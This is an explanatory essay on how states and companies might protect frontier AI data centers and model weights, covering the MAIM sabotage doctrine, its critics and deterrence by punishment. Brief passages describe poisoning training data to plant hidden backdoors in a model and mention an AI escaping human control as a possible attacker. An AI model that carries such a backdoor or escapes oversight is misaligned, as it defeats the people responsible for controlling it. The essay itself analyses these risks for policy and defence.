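# Security doctrines for AI systems that run on civilian and commercial infrastructure

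## What is being protected, who owns it, and what a security doctrine is

A security doctrine is a settled view of which attacks matter, how to prevent or survive them, and who must act. Governments worked out such views for nuclear weapons over several decades. They have not yet done so for artificial intelligence, although the most capable AI systems now matter to both armies and businesses. Private companies develop these systems and run them in commercial data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips. The data centers draw on public power grids, share networks with other users and get many of their parts from foreign suppliers. States disagree about how to protect them from theft, sabotage and physical attack, and about whether ideas from nuclear deterrence apply.

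The gap is well known in the United States. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who placed a national deterrence strategy for AI among the field's ten most important tasks. No US office is currently responsible for writing one. The cloud engineer Rough (2025) argues in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* that US military doctrine also has no fully developed model for infrastructure that profit-seeking companies own and operate.

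### From the chip maker to the user

Such a doctrine would have to cover more than one company even at a single site. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its largest data center is in Abilene, Texas, but it owns neither the chips nor the buildings there.

Nvidia designs the chips but has no factories of its own. It relies heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists a disruption in Taiwan among the main risks to Nvidia's business. Once the chips are delivered, Oracle, a cloud provider that rents out computing from data centers, owns them and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an estimate based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. In September 2026 Oracle said it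 had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI expects all eight to be running by November 1, at 824 megawatts and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. For scale, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* likens the needs of a 100-megawatt data center to those of a city such as Dayton, Ohio.

The buildings have other owners. Crusoe (2025), a data center builder, announced a $15 billion joint venture with the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by Blue Owl, an asset manager, to finance the buildings. Crusoe also operates the site, and Oracle leases it for 15 years, as The Decoder reported. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) says that another company, Lancium, is responsible only for finding the land and providing the power infrastructure.

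Electricity arrives over the Texas grid, where the operator, ERCOT, balances supply and demand and utility companies own the lines. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) describes a direct grid connection as the main source and the on-site gas turbines as eventual backup. Argus Media instead describes gas-fired generation supplemented by renewable power and batteries. The site's defenders need to know which account is right, because that determines whether the transmission lines or the gas supply is the weaker point.

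The users are at the far end of the chain. OpenAI's customers, who include individuals and companies that build its models into their own products, have a contract but own nothing in Abilene. Government users are often in the same position. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google host work for the US Department of Defense under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program, and Rough points out that military tasks therefore depend on service-level agreements, the commercial contracts in which a provider promises a set quality of service. Oracle supplies both OpenAI and the Pentagon, though not necessarily from the same buildings. The Foreign Policy Research Institute goes further and argues that military and civilian users already share the same commercial power and servers. A site that serves both at once is called a dual-use facility.

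Other chains are shorter. Google, for example, designs AI chips, owns data centers and trains its own models. But the split between developer and landlord at Abilene is common enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every chip. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for their computing. As a result, the developer often does not control the building that holds its model, even though it would lose most if the model were stolen. The landlord would lose most from a fire.

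### The assets and the harm done to each

OpenAI does own the model weights at Abilene, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. The weights are stored in a set of files, and the harm here is copying, because whoever copies the files can run the model. Gekker and colleagues value the weights of frontier models at billions of dollars in research and development, and the experts they consulted consistently reported that foreign states are actively targeting US AI capabilities.

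An attacker can corrupt training, the process that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to fit large amounts of text and other data. Doctored examples in the data, or changes to the training software, may produce a model that behaves normally except in circumstances the attacker has chosen. The developer may not look for a fault, because nothing is missing or has stopped working.

A third asset is the running service, which needs protection from interruption. On October 20, 2025, a fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. No attack caused the fault, but an attacker could get the same result by flooding the network, disabling the software that assigns work to machines, or cutting the power.

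Buildings and power equipment can also burn or break. A 2021 fire at an OVHcloud data center in France, which Rough attributes to equipment failure, knocked out about 3.6 million websites. In September 2025, Rough could still describe physical attacks on data centers as unprecedented, but in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026).

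The last asset is the staff. Engineers have access rights and unwritten knowledge, such as which training methods failed and why. A foreign service can recruit them, pay them or threaten their relatives. Gekker and colleagues list coercion of AI personnel as a separate class of hostile act, alongside weight theft, sabotage of infrastructure and supply chain attacks. A supply chain attack is better understood as a route to other harms than as a separate harm, because a tampered chip or software component can help an attacker copy, corrupt or interrupt an AI system.

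These harms differ in how far the victim can repair them, and the theft of weights is the hardest to repair. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may learn of the theft only when a rival runs the model, or may never learn of it. A company can replace a stolen password so that the old one stops working, but a stolen copy of the weights works on its own, whatever the company does to the original. The thief can duplicate the files, move them to machines with no outside connection and pass them on, and no one could verify a promise to delete them. The same problem applies to older kinds of secrets. According to Rough, North Korean hackers took about 235 gigabytes of classified files from South Korea's military data center in 2016. South Korea could close the breach afterwards, but it could not take back what the hackers had learned.

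A thief needs a large number of chips to run a frontier model for many users, and a stolen model becomes outdated as its developer trains better ones. Both limit the damage from theft. When the concern is commercial or military advantage, the owner loses its lead only for as long as that lead would have lasted. The model's age offers much less protection if the model could help its user attack power grids or build weapons, because the stolen copy can still do everything it could when it was stolen.

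An outage is different because the developer still has everything it needs to start again. It can restart the machines, or load another copy of the weights in a different region and send users there. Customers can't recover the lost hours or what they failed to do in them, but the service returns. Replacing destroyed equipment takes longer. Large transformers, which convert high-voltage electricity for a site's use, take the longest to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives waiting times of more than two years in one passage and more than four in another, and counts only two US plants able to make the largest units.

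Destroyed data and corrupted training fall between theft and outage in how much can be repaired after an attack. In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers with ties to the country's security service reportedly wiped 300 terabytes at a Russian data center, whose customers could recover their data only if they had kept copies elsewhere. A developer with a corrupted model can return to an earlier saved version if it discovers the corruption and can tell when it began. Defenders have to do almost all their work against weight theft before an attack, but they can do a good part of their work on outages afterwards.

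### The basic terms

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by changing what the attacker expects to gain or lose. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate. For example, a government might announce that it will impose economic sanctions on any state that steals model weights. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, a developer might keep its weights encrypted even while chips are computing with them, so that an intruder who reaches the machine leaves with unreadable data. Denial, unlike punishment, does not depend on identifying the attacker.

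Resilience is the ability to keep working through an attack or to recover quickly from it. When Russian missiles struck Ukraine's command infrastructure, Kyiv moved intelligence and targeting data into cloud systems and carried on with little disruption. Resilience can also deter, because an attack that achieves little may not be worth the trouble. Some writers therefore treat resilience as a kind of denial.

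Attribution is establishing who carried out an attack, either privately or with proof the public will find credible. An intelligence agency may be certain of a culprit because it has read the attackers' messages, yet be unable to publish them without losing its access. Gekker and colleagues judge that the US government can generally identify the culprit privately in major cyber operations but finds it harder to produce publicly credible proof, which leaves the attacker able to deny involvement.

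Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a network to disrupt it in a later crisis. For example, intruders might enter the control system of an electricity substation, change nothing and wait for a war. (The word can also refer to a government placing defensive tools or supplies in advance.) A defender who finds such intruders often cannot tell whether they came to spy or to prepare sabotage, because the two look the same up to that point.

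### What nuclear deterrence relied on

Many of these ideas took their present form in the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nuclear deterrence rested on conditions that planners could mostly take for granted. States owned the weapons and commanded the people who handled them. Few states had any, and only nine do today. An attack would be impossible to miss, and the victim could expect to know who had launched it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, names the two means of identifying the attacker: satellites that detect missile launches, and nuclear forensics, the analysis of material and debris to establish where a weapon came from.

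The fourth condition was a force that could retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines hidden at sea served this purpose, because an attacker that could not find them could not disarm its victim. The fifth was a clear line between use and non-use. States tested weapons, moved them and made threats with them, but everyone could tell whether one had exploded over a city.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | AI infrastructure | Does the comparison hold? |
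|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Great powers, first the US and the Soviet Union | Great powers, first the US and China | Yes |
| Stakes | National survival | Military and economic advantage, perhaps more | Largely, though the highest stakes are still a forecast |
| Ownership | States own the weapons | Companies own most chips, buildings and weights | Poorly |
| Number of actors | Nine states with weapons | Few frontier developers, many possible attackers | In part |
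| Visible, attributable attacks | Launch detection and forensics | Explosions are obvious; theft and corruption can stay hidden | Mainly for physical attack |
| Retaliation after a first strike | Hidden submarines and other surviving forces | Data centers cannot strike back, but a state's other forces survive their loss | Poorly |
| Line between use and non-use | One detonation crosses it | Spying and sabotage can begin with the same intrusion | Poorly |

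The nuclear comparison is strongest on rivalry and stakes. Clancy and Naugle note that Cold War planners kept target lists of airfields, missile silos and their supporting facilities, and they find it plausible that states will also list the data centers that train and run military AI as targets. Many of the people who defend AI systems also expect model weights to become a source of geopolitical advantage. That expectation may prove right, but it is weaker evidence than was available after 1945, when the effect of nuclear weapons was already known.

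Private ownership makes it less clear whether a government would retaliate for an attack. A government that threatens retaliation for an attack on a missile silo is defending its own property, so attackers have little reason to doubt that it cares. If the target is a company's data center, they have to guess. Gekker and colleagues argue that rivals may reasonably regard theft or sabotage as an acceptable risk, because the United States has not clearly committed to protecting these assets or said how it would respond to an attack on them. The data center may also be in a third country, which raises the question of whose territory is being attacked and which government's dispute it is.

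Retaliation also differs from the nuclear case, where the forces under threat were also the ones that would retaliate, so a successful first strike could end the contest. A state that lost its largest data centers would still have its missiles, navy and power to impose sanctions. This makes a disarming strike less of a danger, but the state would have to retaliate by other means, and the attacker may doubt that a government would use force over damaged computers. Generous and colleagues worry that AI might one day yield a breakthrough that prevents a country from responding to an attack at all.

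They are also uncertain where peace would end and war would begin. They think a lead of several months in AI might be large enough to tempt a rival to strike data centers, but states have not made clear which actions of this kind they would treat as acts of war, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets. Rough asks the same about a cyberattack on a Chinese data center that trains military systems and finds no settled legal answer. An AI system that had escaped human control is a possible attacker with no nuclear counterpart. It might not respond to threats because, as Generous and colleagues note, deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behavior.

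Five doctrines address these conditions in different ways. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, states would refrain from seeking AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. Supporters of deterrence by punishment want governments to make clear that they will punish anyone who steals or sabotages AI assets. Persistent engagement means continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to retaliate. Advocates of hardening want laboratories and data centers to keep out even the most capable states. The US research organization RAND sets this standard as the highest of its five security levels for model weights. Those who put resilience first assume that some attacks will succeed and want AI services to continue through them or return quickly.

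## Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

The MAIM doctrine comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They forecast that great powers will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance through AI. They recommend that governments maintain this threat and make it predictable, because they think an unregulated race is more likely to escalate out of control.

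### From a lead in AI to an attack on a data center

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. A state that alone had such a system could design weapons faster than its rivals could copy or counter them, and it might find a way around their nuclear forces. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of the doctrine, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on this speed than on any single weapon. They argue that states can live with most military disadvantages, but that a rival with sole control of superintelligence would leave them unable to resist at all. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure those states.

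The lead would grow through an intelligence recursion, the doctrine's term for a process in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation designs the next. A country that was a few months ahead at the start could be far ahead by the end. People would supervise little of the work, so the developer might also lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. A rival government therefore has reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

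Such a project would also be easy to disrupt. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get in. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it would rather spend on staying ahead.

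Under the doctrine, states would respond to a rival's AI projects in steps. A state first spies on the projects. If it sees a threat, it turns to covert sabotage, for instance by degrading a training run so that the model learns badly. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the personal view of David Abecassis, a critic of the doctrine, describes two uses for this gradual escalation. It gives the rival a chance to back down, and it lets an attacker who is unsure whether mild measures work try them first. If both sides foresee the whole sequence, neither should start a project that it expects to lose.

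Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect this standoff to stay calm on its own. They want states to tell each other which projects they would treat as a threat and how they would respond. They also want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and propose transparency measures, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They advise against hardening so drastic that a rival would see it as an escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the result as an arrangement meant to last for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

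### What owners would have to accept

Most of these measures would apply to private property. Inspections would require a company to reveal, directly or through a trusted device, where its chips are and what they are computing. At a cloud provider's data center, inspections could expose other customers' data as well as the developer's methods.

Owners would also have to leave their projects open to attack. In a December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney says that anyone who prefers MAIM to a US race for superintelligence should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security lets rivals see more of a project and disrupt it by cyberattack, so they have less need for missiles, but it also makes the model's weights easier for them to copy. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* says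 that theft is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

Delaney would put data centers far from people and apart from important civilian and military infrastructure. Distance alone does not ensure that separation, because a remote site on a public grid shares transmission lines with towns and hospitals, and an attack on the power supply may cut them off too. The doctrine is also meant to spare data centers that only run consumer services, but outsiders would struggle to identify them, since the same chips can train a model one week and run consumer services the next. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialized AI infrastructure as one possible remedy.

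No company has a commercial reason to accept all of this voluntarily, so governments would have to impose it through permits, contracts or law. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say which method governments should use or who would compensate the owners after an attack.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

Much of the early criticism took the nuclear comparison in the doctrine's name literally. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI fails the conditions on red lines, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding. They leave open whether forces would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed and whether the AI would stay under control.

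Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM rests on preemption rather than retaliation. A state disrupts a project it sees as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. It therefore matters much less whether a state's forces would survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the doctrine does not require attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason not to start, no matter who would carry it out.

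This reply succeeds on the basic logic but works less well for the ladder of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, mild attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, but this requires the rival to know who attacked. If a training run fails and the engineers blame faulty chips or suspect the wrong country, they don't learn whose line they crossed or whom their government should talk to. The saboteur therefore has to choose between hiding to avoid reprisals and revealing its responsibility so that the rival understands the attack as a warning.

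Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target of threatened sabotage can also deter it by threatening to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of a US project might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous because, as Delaney adds, China does not seem able to carry out a long-range strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear.

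A related objection is that sabotage would lack legitimacy. Wildeford and Delaney say that governments treat AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. Iran's strikes in March 2026 showed that a state will attack data centers, but an attack by one nuclear power on another over a training run would be a far more extreme step. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defense. They expect opinion to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

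The prediction about how opinion will develop may be right, and outsiders might come to excuse sabotage. But the target decides whether to retaliate, and a government that regards its own program as legitimate has no reason to accept the attacker's description of it. The reply therefore doesn't explain why the target would let the sabotage pass.

### Seeing when a rival crosses the line

A threat of preemption still needs some idea of what would trigger it. Hendrycks has proposed the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research, as a red line. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, because once such systems are running, the developer may need little time to turn them into a decisive weapon, and the rival would have to notice and respond very fast. Developers also approach the line gradually. Each new model speeds up researchers a little more than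 the last, and no single step seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem.

States could set the limit earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. Abecassis sees a problem with this too, because AI abilities tend to advance together. A company that trains a better programming model for ordinary customers has probably also built a better AI researcher. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from outside the company, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and often find ways to extend its abilities after training.

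Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Although no one knows exactly where that threshold lies, no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also rely on imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is too vague to serve as a threshold, and they expect regular talks between governments to narrow the uncertainty.

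A vague red line can deter, but the power grid is an awkward example. Everyone can see a blackout, whereas a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, would happen inside a company's machines. A state that leaves its response vague still has to know what it is responding to. The example also weakens the case for deterrence by sabotage. If a vague nuclear threat has kept attackers away from the US power grid, a similar threat could keep saboteurs away from US data centers.

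Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, argues that the doctrine relies too heavily on counting computing power, chips and data centers. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply with Khoja.) Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much, and satellites cannot detect them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model it had developed with far less money and infrastructure than comparable US models required.

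Spying on AI development is harder when progress is fast and the work is spread out. A breakthrough might be over before spies understand it. Arnold counted at least a dozen US laboratories working on frontier models, many spread over several sites. He also thought China could spy more easily, since Western laboratories were poorly protected while Chinese firms had close ties to a state with wide powers of surveillance. If so, the vulnerability is less mutual than the doctrine's name suggests. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent with enough access to measure a rival's progress could also steal the rival's work.

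A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. Each government would know that the other faced the same uncertainty. Arnold fears that each would then expect to be attacked if it seemed close to superintelligence, and would conclude that it should strike first.

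Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that this risk comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They give the same answer to Rehman and colleagues, who warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. The race would make states fearful even without MAIM, but the argument is weaker for attacks, because governments that had planned, rehearsed and publicly justified sabotage would probably find it easier to act on a false alarm. The reply supports the narrower claim that orderly threats are safer than disorderly ones, and even that depends on states being able to check their suspicions.

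Inspections are supposed to provide that check, but Abecassis argues that the plan to obtain them is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but states need something like inspections to know when to make the threat. The only solution he sees is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and he expects states to resist that as blackmail.

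Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with what each state's spies and hackers can do alone and grow into verification later. This avoids the circularity only if espionage is good enough from the start. The lax security they describe makes that plausible for now, at least for China. It becomes less plausible as laboratories improve their security for ordinary reasons, such as keeping out criminals.

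### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis doubts that a state could do more than slow a dangerous project down, even if it discovered the project in time to act. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and lose only some of their progress. Malicious software can destroy equipment, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, but even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. AI hardware is spread across different sites, makes and operators, and staff who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it went far. It would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with bombs or missiles.

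Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the results of any such game depend on players' assumptions about how well sabotage works. Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar view, noting that owners can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere or divide it among many sites.

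Hendrycks and Khoja counter that AI development is still concentrated. Moving it underground or splitting it up would take years, and the developer would lose some of its lead. Delaney mentions another possibility that needs no physical damage. An attacker could plant hidden flaws in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so, and the victim's armed forces might then refuse to trust the model with anything important. This loss of trust would matter most in the uses that other states fear.

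For now, sabotage could probably delay a leading developer by months. That would help a close rival catch up, but it would not by itself persuade the developer to give up, as deterrence requires.

### What the developer stands to lose

Rehman and colleagues object that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence, because a state that halts its own program loses roughly as much as one whose program a rival destroys, since both end up without a program.

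Suppose a developer gains V if its project wins, and neither gains nor loses anything if it stops voluntarily. Sabotage succeeds with probability s, in which case the developer forgoes V and also loses C. Racing is then worth (1 − s)V − sC on average, so the threat deters the developer only if sC exceeds (1 − s)V. With invented values of 100 for V and 0.8 for s, the developer has a one-in-five chance of gaining 100, which is worth 20 on average. Deterrence then requires 0.8C to exceed 20, so C must exceed 25.

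The objection is correct within this simple model. If stopping leaves the developer about as badly off as being sabotaged, C is close to zero. Racing is then worth 20 and stopping is worth nothing, so the developer races. It would race even if sabotage worked 99 times in 100, because it loses nothing extra by taking the remaining chance of success.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds (s) | Average value of racing if C is zero | Extra loss (C) needed to deter |
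|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | More than 400 |
| 0.5 | 50 | More than 100 |
| 0.8 | 20 | More than 25 |
| 0.95 | 5 | More than about 5.3 |

In practice C, the extra loss from being attacked rather than stopping early, is above zero and depends on the kind of attack. A developer that stops early keeps its buildings and chips and can sell their services to ordinary customers. A missile would destroy those assets, a heavy loss at a site as expensive as Abilene, while corrupting a training run does far less harm because the machines survive. More severe attacks therefore cause a larger extra loss, but a rival is less willing to carry them out. Delaney expects the likelihood of Chinese action to fall steeply between cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The attacks a rival would carry out most readily therefore deter least. Abecassis draws the same conclusion from deterrence theory, arguing that denial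 alone looks too weak, so the doctrine would have to rely on punishment, with a much greater danger of war.

His point about delay makes matters worse. If C is 10, one attempt is worth 12 on average. A developer that can start again after every attack would fail four times on average before it succeeded, at a total cost of 40, and would come out 60 ahead. (This ignores the value of lost time, which could be large if a rival is close.)

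A developer that fears its rival is also harder to deter. Suppose the developer believes that, unless it wins, its rival has an even chance of reaching superintelligence, which would mean a loss of 100 for the developer. Stopping then carries an expected loss of 50, and the threat works only if C exceeds 37.5. If the developer could be sure that its rival had stopped too, the threshold would return to 25. Inspections would therefore help to deter both sides, as well as detect violations.

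Private ownership complicates the decision further, because the company that decides to race may not bear most of the loss. At Abilene, much of it would fall on Oracle and the owners of the buildings rather than OpenAI. A government could take the whole loss into account, but it would first have to take the decision away from companies. Abecassis suggests that governments may instead leave companies alone, for fear of reducing their own side's chance of winning.

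Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Rehman and colleagues that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. Part of this reply succeeds. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all the recursion, so a developer could avoid sabotage by choosing a slower method instead of stopping. If the slower method brought a gain of 30, the developer would prefer it to a race worth 20, even with C at zero. The RAND objection assumes that the only alternative to racing is to have no program. That assumption is false if the rival tolerates some programs, provided the rival can tell the two methods apart and the developer trusts it to leave the slower one alone.

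In the rest of their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both points may be true and useful to the state making the threats. But they don't answer the objection, because they describe what happens after deterrence has failed, when Hendrycks and Khoja say other states would consider "sober next steps".

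### Whether leaders would believe the argument

Deterrence through sabotage assumes that leaders see superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would threaten the survival of a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow. No one could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off outside networks. A country with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

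Wildeford and Delaney doubt that so large a lead would arise. At the time of writing, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. Neither side can prove its case, because no one has yet observed a full recursion.

The doctrine can work despite some uncertainty here, because it depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, argues in the same volume as Fearon that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. But Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their US counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If they stay skeptical and turn out to be wrong, China might not threaten anyone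 until it was too late.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the forecast, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay US development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Their product is about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his own definitions, however, the first two steps already produce that delay, with a probability of 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance of a delay followed by American restraint, which distinguishes deterrence from a campaign of sabotage. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, but Delaney takes the doctrine seriously and still thinks it will probably not work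 as described.

Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rely on resilience to deter conflict without disrupting US progress.

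## Retaliating against attackers and disrupting them in advance

Under MAIM, a government threatens a rival's AI project. A government can also act against whoever attacks its own country's AI systems, either by declaring that it will retaliate or by persistent engagement, which means disrupting hackers before an attack succeeds. Supporters of persistent engagement think declared threats have failed to deter most hacking. Supporters of both approaches also favor better defenses, but they doubt that companies can hold off foreign states by defense alone.

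### A declared threat to punish

A presidential memorandum of October 2024 made it US policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services, and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against adversaries free-riding on US innovation. But the government has not said how it would respond to an attack. Gekker and colleagues think this silence fails to deter attackers without removing the risk of escalation, because the United States may still retaliate after a serious incident.

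They trace much of the uncertainty to private ownership. A strategy would have to specify what companies owe the government and what help they can expect when a foreign state targets them. It would also have to deal with conflicts of interest. For instance, a developer with customers in the attacker's country might prefer a quiet settlement to sanctions that cut off that market.

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely classified policy to help officials choose a response, and a short public declaration that is deliberately less specific. If the government published an exact penalty for stealing model weights, a rival could work out whether the weights were worth the penalty, and any milder response would look like weakness. The declaration still has to be definite enough for foreign leaders to believe it, even if they expect to deny responsibility for an attack.

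Gekker and colleagues want independent researchers to draft principles that match each kind of hostile act to a level of response. They don't assign the levels themselves, but a government might, for example, expel diplomats over an attempt to recruit an engineer, impose sanctions over the theft of model weights, and consider a harsher response if an attack cut the power to a data center and the town around it.

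States can respond to attacks with sanctions and diplomatic measures, and they have good reason not to rely on threats of hacking. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The End of the Gray Zone* that a state that reveals a cyber weapon to frighten a rival also shows the rival which weakness to fix. Nuclear weapons don't lose their power when a state displays them. The US Department of Defense conceded in 2023 that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation deter very little. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to change this by producing attacks faster than victims can recover from them. A state could then reveal an attack without losing the ability to threaten its rival. Two of the five work at Dreadnode, a company that builds AI for offensive hacking, so they have a commercial interest in that forecast.

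A government that publicly declares certain AI assets strategic may reveal to rivals which ones are valuable and which it fears it cannot protect. The risk is smaller for a site like Abilene, which anyone can find in satellite images and press releases, than for an obscure supplier or a small research team whose importance outsiders have not noticed. A government could reduce the risk by naming the acts it will punish instead of the assets it wants to protect.

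### How experts ranked the proposal

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, but only the 14 who attended a workshop rated the importance of each proposal. Seven of them came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven other experts estimated how hard each proposal would be to carry out.

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89. A proposal for the government to share threat intelligence with AI laboratories was second, with 46.75. The "#10" in the heading of the deterrence chapter is almost certainly an editing mistake. The summary tables, the full ranking in Appendix B and the underlying scores all put deterrence first, and the headings of other proposals match those tables.

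First place means less than it seems to, because of how the scores were built. The experts rated proposals from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. They did this to reflect the wording of the scoring guide, but it makes a single 5 worth as much as ten 4s. Participants could also leave a proposal unrated. Only one set of ratings produces the published score for deterrence:

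| Proposal | Experts who rated it | Ratings of 5 | Ratings of 4 | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 2 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with laboratories | 12 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4.3 |

Only the combination in the second row fits both the published score and the low level of disagreement reported for that proposal. On the plain five-point scale, intelligence sharing would have scored higher than the deterrence strategy. The experts also disagreed more about deterrence than about anything else in the top ten. Four people thought it extremely important, but the workshop did not reach a consensus in its favor.

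The deterrence proposal did not rank in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a measure that divides importance by the expected effort and by one plus the number of existing projects. It scored 0.18, while an online library of security guidance, which the experts considered far less important, scored 2.29.

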